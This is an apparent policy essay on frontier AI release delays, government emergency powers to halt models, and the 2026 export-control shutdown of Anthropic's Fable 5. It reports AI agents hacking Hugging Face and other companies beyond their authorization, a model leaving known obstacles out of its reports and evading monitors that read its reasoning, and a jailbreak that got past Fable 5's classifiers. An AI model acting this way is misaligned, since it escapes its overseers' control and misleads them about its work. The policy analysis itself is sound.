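With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was more worried about the model taking unauthorised actions than about criminals. It had reason to worry, because in July it had announced that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the site's servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such incidents at different companies.

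OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and had resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

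It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem. The company published its test results for the replacement on launch day in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

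Leaving out known obstacles is worryingly similar to a fault OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra. But these comparisons were between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI scrapped. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, and the score OpenAI considered good enough, to know whether OpenAI fixed the fault or lowered its standards.

The episode shows that a company can abandon a finished model because of its behaviour shortly before a planned launch, without a government order. The delay was fairly short, and OpenAI decided when it ended.

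### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to a limited set of users, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview at first, but Google presented Argon as its new frontier model, not as something too dangerous to sell. Companies may restrict a launch for safety, but they also commonly do so when computing power is short, so a restricted launch alone is weak evidence of restraint.

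Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, after a misconfiguration gave it access to the internet. This incident may have contributed to the delay, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

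Zuckerberg's example could support either side of the argument about slowing down. If Meta delayed a risky model without being part of any general slowdown, companies can sometimes handle these decisions alone. But the public learned of the delay from Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and was using the example to argue against wider restraint.

### Three delays at Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced different kinds of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage about finished models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which look for signs of abuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened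 its monitoring.

The six-week delay concerned a later generation of models. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights. Pretraining hadn't begun, so there was no finished model to release, although some reports described this as a six-week delay to a release.

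Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's current models. Scripps News noted that the company had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Smaller research projects inside the company would also continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The release pause was to last until the classifiers improved, and Amodei said he would extend the pretraining delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

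Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the pretraining delay. There had been rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

In November, Anthropic held back new models until its safeguards caught up, which is very similar to what older versions of its scaling policy had promised. It was no longer bound to do this, so the decision is good evidence that the company's leaders were still willing to delay a release. It is weaker evidence about what they will do next time, because they set the standard for the classifiers themselves and can decide at any point that the classifiers meet it.

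### What does a delay cost?

Delays also take up staff time. After its models' unauthorised actions became known in the summer, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In November the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

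Lost sales are harder for outsiders to measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. But he is the chief executive describing his own company, and Mowshowitz's judgement seems fairer. Writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

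Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a company's lead, or all of it. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company lost six weeks of a year completely, it would make as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92. The delay might well make Anthropic lose its position among its competitors while hardly slowing the technology down.

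### Did rivals wait?

AI companies have mostly not used this freedom. Google announced Argon two days after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. It claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused general release of its own new frontier models.

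OpenAI and Anthropic also kept selling other models while they held some back. In both August and September, Axios described the two companies as slowing or pausing parts of their work, but said that "neither is stopping". After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Elon Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow down but that companies could choose not to deploy new capabilities publicly, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, withholding a new model protects the public from its misuse but does much less to slow a race inside the companies, where withheld models can help build their successors.

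Anthropic has begun to address this in a small way. It is trying a 14-day wait between training a more capable model and letting that model help with research on the next one.

Competition can also push companies towards more caution. In September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same. Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

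Altman's pledge suggests that the effect is real. But earlier the same year, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause because of what its rivals were doing. So companies copied a commitment that was fairly easy to keep, but Anthropic abandoned a harder one. These are only two examples, but they are roughly what one would expect of companies under commercial pressure.

### Is caution good advertising?

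Anthropic's critics have long suspected that it talks about danger to make its products sound impressive, or to bring about regulation that would burden smaller competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged the accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and replied that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

The critics could point to Anthropic's share price, which rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the November delays, a gain of more than $150 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. However, the rise may have had little to do with safety. The shares had fallen a long way since their first day of trading and may have recovered, and investors might have been excited by the encryption rumours. Even if investors rewarded the delays, that wouldn't show that Anthropic announced them for investors' benefit.

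The reasons companies give for a delay are better evidence. Saying that Mythos Preview was too powerful to sell made Anthropic look impressive, so it was reasonable to suspect hype. But OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within its authority, and Anthropic admitted in November that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Business customers don't want to hear either of those things, so the hype theory explains these admissions much less well than it explains the Mythos announcement.

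The worry about protecting incumbents is more persuasive with Glasswing, because it gave some large companies an advantage over their competitors. This could happen even if Anthropic chose its partners purely on security grounds. A company that wants to fix the most widely used software first will go to the companies that make it, which tend to be large already.

Amodei's theory also depends on caution benefiting the company to some extent, because rivals copy a safety practice when it attracts staff or customers. But this rewards visible restraint, whether or not it reduces the danger. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence other companies, so it encourages them to race for more powerful AI while also encouraging them to be careful. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

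Many people who worry about AI safety disagree with him. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable ones.

### Can outsiders check?

By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. In principle, evaluators with the same access as employees could find out whether a paused model is really idle, or whether a safety test came out as badly as the company says. But according to Mowshowitz, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

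Companies also publish reports on the risks of their models. Mowshowitz finds many of them valuable and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, but he worries that a company could game such a report quite easily if it wanted to. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53, a California law, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Amodei accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution".

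Outsiders have often learned what happened only long afterwards. On 18 September, after inquiries from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May.

When OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some of its work, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If the pause lasted several weeks, it had probably already begun when Anthropic made that argument.

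## When does danger justify government stepping in?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because its leaders thought that was best. Just Security asked what would happen if the next such model came from a company whose leaders saw the same abilities and chose a broad, rapid launch. Someone who wants companies to make most release decisions can still want a backstop for that case, meaning a power the government uses only when a company's own decision leaves a grave danger in place.

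A backstop lets a company release a model unless officials find a reason to stop it. This is weaker than licensing, under which nobody may release a model without permission. In June 2026, Amodei asked for something in between, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. He wanted every frontier model to go through technical testing and auditing, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

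The argument for government as a backstop has four premises: a release can harm people who never agreed to the risk, the developer doesn't bear the full loss, damages paid afterwards can't repair a catastrophe, and only government holds certain relevant intelligence and can bind every firm. All four are at least partly true, but each has a corresponding argument against government action.

### Harm to people who never agreed

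A hospital can lose its patient records to a criminal who used an AI model, even if nobody at the hospital has ever used one. Unlike the model's customers, the hospital can't decide whether the model is worth the risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly argued that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears, although it called the June order against Anthropic arbitrary.

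Halting a model also harms people who never agreed to the halt. The same hospital may have been using the model to find security flaws in its own software. According to CEPA, a think tank, the request behind the June order amounted to "fix this code", which defenders ask of a model every day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. A government could exempt defenders it trusts, but a small hospital is unlikely to get onto an official list, just as it was unlikely to join Project Glasswing.

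The lack of consent is a good reason for somebody other than the developer to have a say, but what they should decide depends on which group of strangers stands to lose more.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a release that has a 5% chance of doing $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release does more harm than good unless customers gain at least $700 million beyond what they pay. But if the victims could recover only $2 billion from the developer, its expected liability would be only $100 million, so it would still expect to profit from the release.

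Victims might recover too little because a company can't pay out more than it owns. This limit matters less for a company as large as Anthropic than for a start-up that publishes its weights. Whatever the developer's size, victims would also have to find out which model a hacker used, and then persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for a stranger's crime.

However, officials don't face all the consequences of their mistakes either. They lose no revenue when they halt a safe model but may lose their jobs if they allow a dangerous one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. They may also act for political reasons. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that no specific statute limits the executive to intervening in the riskiest uses of AI, so an administration could punish a company it considers "too woke".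 It adds that Emil Michael expects the government to use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The policy analyst Neil Chilson, cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, worries that informal vetoes favour well-connected companies.

Most of these worries are reasons to limit the government's power to intervene, not to withhold it entirely. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* suggests limits for state governors that would also suit a federal backstop. Officials would need objective findings before acting, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. An emergency declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short time, such as 14 days. The law would also prohibit the most sweeping measures, such as seizing property. Several states restricted their governors' emergency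 powers only after the governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Cato would rather set the rules before a crisis.

Limits like these would stop a temporary order from becoming permanent, but they would do less to protect a company from a short order issued out of spite, since it can lose many customers in 14 days.

### Too late for damages

Some harms are permanent, such as deaths caused by the failure of a hospital's systems, while others, such as the loss of a company's servers, can be repaired with money. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually adapted to a technology after a disaster. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher think that waiting for a disaster could be fatal with misaligned AI, because people might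 be unable to recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than they are.

That argument depends on how bad the harm could get. Companies recover from most cyberattacks, even expensive ones, and courts can award damages for them, so liability may be enough for these harms. Liability also has much of its effect before anything goes wrong, because a company that expects to pay for damage takes more care.

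A government that wants to prevent harm has to predict it, which is harder than judging it afterwards, when a jury knows that an attack happened. An official looking at a jailbreak has to estimate what attackers could do with it, and may not have the expertise. In June the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak of Fable 5 had revealed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the former White House AI czar David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic said it was a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous.

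This objection applies to a government that acts without experts, but a government can hire them. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Helen Toner, who runs a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, calls for a technically capable agency that works closely with companies on how they build and test their models. Until such an agency exists, officials will depend heavily on information from the companies they are supposed to check, or from those companies' rivals and business partners.

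### What only government can know and do

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group has already broken into several water companies and lacks only the programming skill to shut them down. A new model might supply that skill. The developer wouldn't discover the group by testing the model, so only the agency has this reason to intervene.

Outsiders can't check secret intelligence, though, so an official with a bad reason for an order can claim to have a good one that is secret. The Atlantic Council noted that nobody publicly disclosed a specific threat in June. The concern reportedly came from Amazon's researchers, and a private company can find a jailbreak without secret intelligence. A judge could read classified evidence in private, which would protect the source and still let someone outside the agency reject a weak case.

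Government can also bind all developers at once. A company that delays a release alone may lose customers to a rival, and companies that agree to delay together may break antitrust law. An order that covers every developer avoids both problems. But the June order covered only one company, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". American officials also have little power over a model that a Chinese company has already published, and CEPA pointed out that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5.

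### What makes a danger imminent?

The usual way to limit the government's emergency power is to require imminent danger, which means serious harm that is likely enough and near enough that ordinary procedure would be too slow. Almost any powerful tool could contribute to a disaster someday, so if that possibility were enough to justify an emergency order, officials could halt any frontier model whenever they liked.

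Severity is the easiest part of the danger to describe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (1977), federal health officials deciding whether a drug is an "imminent hazard" consider the number, kind, severity and duration of the injuries they expect. For an AI model, officials would also need to consider whether the damage could spread, as it might with a pathogen or a self-copying computer program.

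The probability of a disaster is harder to estimate because several things have to go wrong together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers can get past a model's safeguards, a 20% chance that a capable group then tries to use it for a major attack, and a 30% chance that the attack works. The chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. A successful jailbreak raises the first number to 100% and the total to 6%. It provides no evidence about the other two numbers, so the overall risk can remain fairly low even after a frightening demonstration.

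OSHA's *Imminent Danger* explains that federal workplace law treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. How near the danger must be therefore depends on how long ordinary enforcement would take. If it would take a year, a danger that is months away can count.

Officials also need to know how much of the harm their order would prevent. Even when a danger is severe, likely and near, the proposed order may do almost nothing to reduce it. The danger is then a reason to find a more effective measure.

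### Closing a mine

American mine inspectors have an emergency power of this kind. Under *Title 30* of the US Code, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must work out which part of the mine it affects and order the operator to get people out of that part. The order must be written and signed, and it must describe the danger in detail. The operator then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, which must follow quickly, but neither the review commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime.

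A mine operator can't prevent such an order by voluntarily withdrawing the miners, because the test is what would happen if normal mining continued. By the same reasoning, a government could make a developer's voluntary pause binding if it had grounds to think the developer would soon end it.

The law sets a slower procedure for a condition that might become an imminent danger but hasn't yet. The inspector gives notice, the government investigates, and anyone affected can ask for a public hearing before miners have to leave. The difference mattered in Utah, where inspectors ordered miners out because the drivers of large diesel vehicles had serious blind spots, according to a summary in Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*. In 1991 the federal mine-safety commission cancelled the order because, although the vehicles might cause a serious accident at some point, the government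 hadn't shown that one was impending.

### Suspending a drug

Phenformin was a pill for adult diabetes. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began the ordinary process of withdrawing the drug in May 1977, which could take another six to twelve months. Officials calculated that between 10 and 700 people could die in that time. In July, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare suspended the drug's approval as an imminent hazard, using a power no Secretary had used before.

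Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the suspension. They argued that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis, and that a risk officials had known about for so long couldn't be one. In his *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. In his view, a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could realistically finish.

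The Secretary had also considered what would happen to patients who suddenly lost the drug, whether the ordinary process would probably end with the drug being withdrawn anyway, and whether a milder measure would work. His order gave manufacturers 90 days to end general sales and kept the drug available to the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Corcoran thought this was reasonable, since suspending a drug needn't mean stopping all use at once.

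### A hearing afterwards

The Constitution ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the government takes away significant property. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court considered a law that required officials to stop a strip mine at once if it created an immediate danger to the public. The operator could then request temporary relief, receive a decision within five days, and later have a full hearing and appeal to the courts.

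A lower court had blocked these emergency orders because it thought the law left inspectors too much discretion. It pointed to three orders against one company that had cost the company a lot of money before failing on appeal. The court also wanted officials to answer requests for relief within 24 hours.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Protecting the public from imminent danger is one of the oldest reasons for the government to act before holding a hearing, and the law defined the danger specifically enough to guide inspectors. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, but thought the successful appeals showed that the review procedure worked.

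Hodel therefore supports a government's case for halting a model quickly if Congress has defined the danger and the company gets a prompt hearing afterwards. It offers much less support without such a statute. The Court was judging the law as written, so it didn't approve any particular order. It also relied on an earlier case in which a later hearing was enough "where only property rights are concerned", so a prompt hearing afterwards may not be enough if releasing a model is also a form of speech.

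### Where the analogy with AI fails

Under the mine and drug laws, whether a danger counts as an emergency depends on whether it can wait for the ordinary procedure, but the United States has no ordinary federal procedure for taking a dangerous model off the market. If the alternative is waiting for Congress, which Amodei said can take several years, almost any serious danger is near enough to be "imminent". Creating a slower, regular procedure would narrow the emergency power, because officials would have to explain why they couldn't use the regular procedure instead.

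Estimates of the danger from frontier models would probably also be much less certain than those for phenformin. Phenformin had already killed people in several countries, and officials could estimate deaths per thousand patients, though their estimates still ranged from four to 60 deaths a month. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models, so officials would have to rely on laboratory tests and on guesses about what attackers want.

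Restricting one product may also fail to remove the danger if people can switch to a substitute. The doctors in the phenformin case objected that other drugs might be just as hazardous, and Corcoran replied that the Secretary could deal with one drug first. That makes sense for a drug, because a patient who stops taking phenformin is no longer exposed to its risks. But an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can try another model and attack the same hospital. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. If that was true, Anthropic had a much stronger objection to the June order than the doctors had to the Secretary's.

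A mine inspector can close one tunnel and leave the rest of the mine open, but withdrawing a general-purpose model stops harmless uses such as homework help along with dangerous ones such as hacking. The nearest equivalent is to block one ability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking skills, but this works only as well as the safeguards that enforce the block.

Finally, both laws assume that the government can still stop the danger. Patients need new supplies of a drug, so ending its sale eventually ends its use. Published weights don't run out, so the government would have to issue an order against an open-weight model before publication, when it would have the least evidence of actual harm.

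### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on substitutes. The figures are invented, although the June shutdown also lasted 19 days. Suppose that a 19-day halt costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $190 million in all. The government fears an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. (A draft bill from Anthropic uses the same sum as one of its triggers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.)

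If the halt would certainly prevent the attack, it pays when the probability of the attack is above 19%, because 19% of $1 billion is $190 million.

Now suppose that attackers can find equal capability elsewhere, so the halt prevents only a fifth of the expected harm. It saves at most $200 million, and the probability must be above 95%. In general, a halt pays when

p > C / (f × H)

where p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of the halt, H is the size of the harm and f is the fraction of it that the halt prevents. With these costs, if f is below 0.19, the halt isn't worth it even if the attack is certain to happen.

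Halting every similar model would prevent more of the harm but cost more. If five equally capable models were on sale and halting each one cost $190 million, halting all five would cost $950 million. Even if this prevented the attack, the threshold would again be 95%.

The probability also has to cover the period in which the halt would prevent attacks. A 19% chance of an attack over a year, spread evenly, is about a 1% chance in any 19 days, so a halt of that length that only interrupts sales would fall far short of the threshold. A halt would be much easier to justify if the developer used the time to make a repair it would otherwise have put off, because the halt would then also prevent later attacks.

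### What the calculation leaves out

The $1 billion covers only damage to property and business. US safety regulators have commonly valued preventing a death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, 100 deaths would double the harm to $2 billion and halve the thresholds, to 9.5% if the halt prevents all the harm and 47.5% if it prevents a fifth. An official who refuses to put a price on lives still has to decide how small a risk of 100 deaths justifies a halt.

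There is also more reason for caution when the harm can't be undone. A government can end an unnecessary halt next week, but it can't undo deaths or retrieve published weights. This matters most when better evidence is on its way. If evaluators need ten days to find out whether a jailbreak works on real targets, a ten-day halt lets the government see the result before deciding what to do. This reasoning doesn't support an indefinite halt during which nobody is testing anything.

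A halt can do lasting damage too. Customers who move to a foreign model may never come back, and a defender who loses a tool for 19 days may miss the flaw that lets an attacker in. If the halt cost defenders an extra $50 million, the basic threshold would rise from 19% to 24%. Companies may also hesitate to report problems if they expect a shutdown in response, which would make later emergencies harder to spot.

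Nobody can estimate the probability of a novel AI-assisted attack to within a few percentage points. One competent expert might say 1% and another 30%, and in the basic example those estimates would lead to opposite decisions. The calculation is still useful because it shows what the experts need to argue about. An official who wants a halt should be able to say how likely the harm is and how much of it the halt would prevent.

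### Is release the wrong moment to intervene?

A government power to block releases does not prevent harm from a model that stays inside the company. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July was internal, as Leicht notes in *Locked Down*, so an order against releasing it would not have prevented the attack. A spy could also steal an unreleased model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public.

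Toner told Axios that release shouldn't be the main safety checkpoint. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so they will pressure anyone whose tests or approval they need first, and the tests could easily be rushed. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. Evaluators could then find a problem before the company announces a launch date and promises the product to customers.

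*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that governments should regulate large AI developers as companies, because a system's abilities come partly from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A company can make a model considerably more dangerous after release by giving it better tools, and a test of the original model would miss this. Banking and insurance regulators often supervise whole companies for the same reason, since risky products change quickly.

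For unreleased models, mine inspection is a better comparison than drug approval. An inspector can order miners out of a dangerous tunnel even if the mine has never sold any coal. Officials could likewise limit which employees use a dangerous model, require closer monitoring or stop a risky experiment. If they were worried about theft, they would need to order better security, because a thief can copy a model's weights even when nobody is running it.

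California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This gives officials some warning, but they still depend on the company's account. Independent assessors would need access to the model itself.

That access creates its own risks, because anyone who can use an unreleased model might leak or misuse it. Leicht also worries that security measures could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. An agency that could test every company's best unreleased model might be tempted to use those models for spying. It would be safer for independent assessors to work inside the companies and report dangers to the government, without handing over the models.

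Release would still need its own check. Selling a model can increase the number of people able to misuse it from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions of customers, and publishing its weights can't be undone. With quarterly assessments alone, a company could finish a model the day after one assessment and publish the weights almost three months before the next.

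## What happened when the US government ordered two models withdrawn, and was it lawful?

In June 2026 the United States had no statute for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, so the Commerce Department used an export statute. The legal argument since then has mostly been about whether a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question into it.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

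Fable 5's classifiers, which block requests resembling hacking, became important in the dispute. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" wider than in any earlier launch. A person can therefore get past the classifiers without getting anything dangerous, because the requests within that margin are mostly harmless.

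Anthropic and the US government had tested Fable 5 together before the launch. A person close to the company claimed the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required such approval, and the source was not neutral, so officials may simply have raised no objection.

By Friday 12 June, the government knew of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials reportedly heard about the research from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Amazon has invested billions of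 dollars in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm.

That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it immediately required Anthropic to have an individual licence to export either model to any destination, or to give it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a lawsuit by one of its customers cited in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

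The order allowed Americans to keep using both models but barred any "foreign person" from using them. That term includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a French student in Boston as well as a French engineer in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped the student. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

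### The talks and the terms

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor because of the Pentagon dispute. Its technical staff met officials almost every day. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder, dealt with Lutnick in person, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list "at any time", and that Fable 5 stayed under the controls. The government therefore brought back the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes some sense because Lutnick could choose who used Mythos 5 but not who signed up for Fable 5.

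Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored general access the next day.

Accounts differ on how long the episode lasted because they count different things. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but ordinary customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the models were offline for 18 days, but Anthropic's dated posts support 19.

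In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also published its own commitments. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

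Anthropic had already worked with US officials on testing for almost two years, so some of this was not new, but the dedicated teams and computing power went further. Anthropic wanted Congress to turn such arrangements into regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. Until Congress did so, the arrangements depended on one company's promises and on the goodwill of officials, who could send another letter.

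Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If an attacker can keep trying, though, a 1% chance of success each time gives 100 independent attempts about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and somebody who makes 100 suspicious requests is also easier for its monitoring to catch. The new classifier also more often blocks ordinary programmers who are only debugging their code, and Fable 5 passes their requests to an older model instead.

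In September, Lutnick said in an interview that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had spoken of a cyber weapon, while Anthropic had described minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic didn't mention the code for exploiting one of these flaws on the day of the order, and disclosed it only on 30 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relies on public reporting, describes a more alarming bypass that gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws.

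Anthropic's best evidence comes from giving the same tasks to several less capable models. It found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If these results are right, the shutdown prevented very little of the harm shown in Amazon's report.

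But the comparison covers only the tasks in that report. Even if other models could do those tasks, officials could reasonably have asked whether the same technique worked on harder ones, because Anthropic considers the model behind Fable 5's safeguards better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had reached only the safety margin. An outside test of that claim would be more persuasive than Anthropic's own assurance.

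CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, provided a partial outside test. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When the committee pressed him on who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

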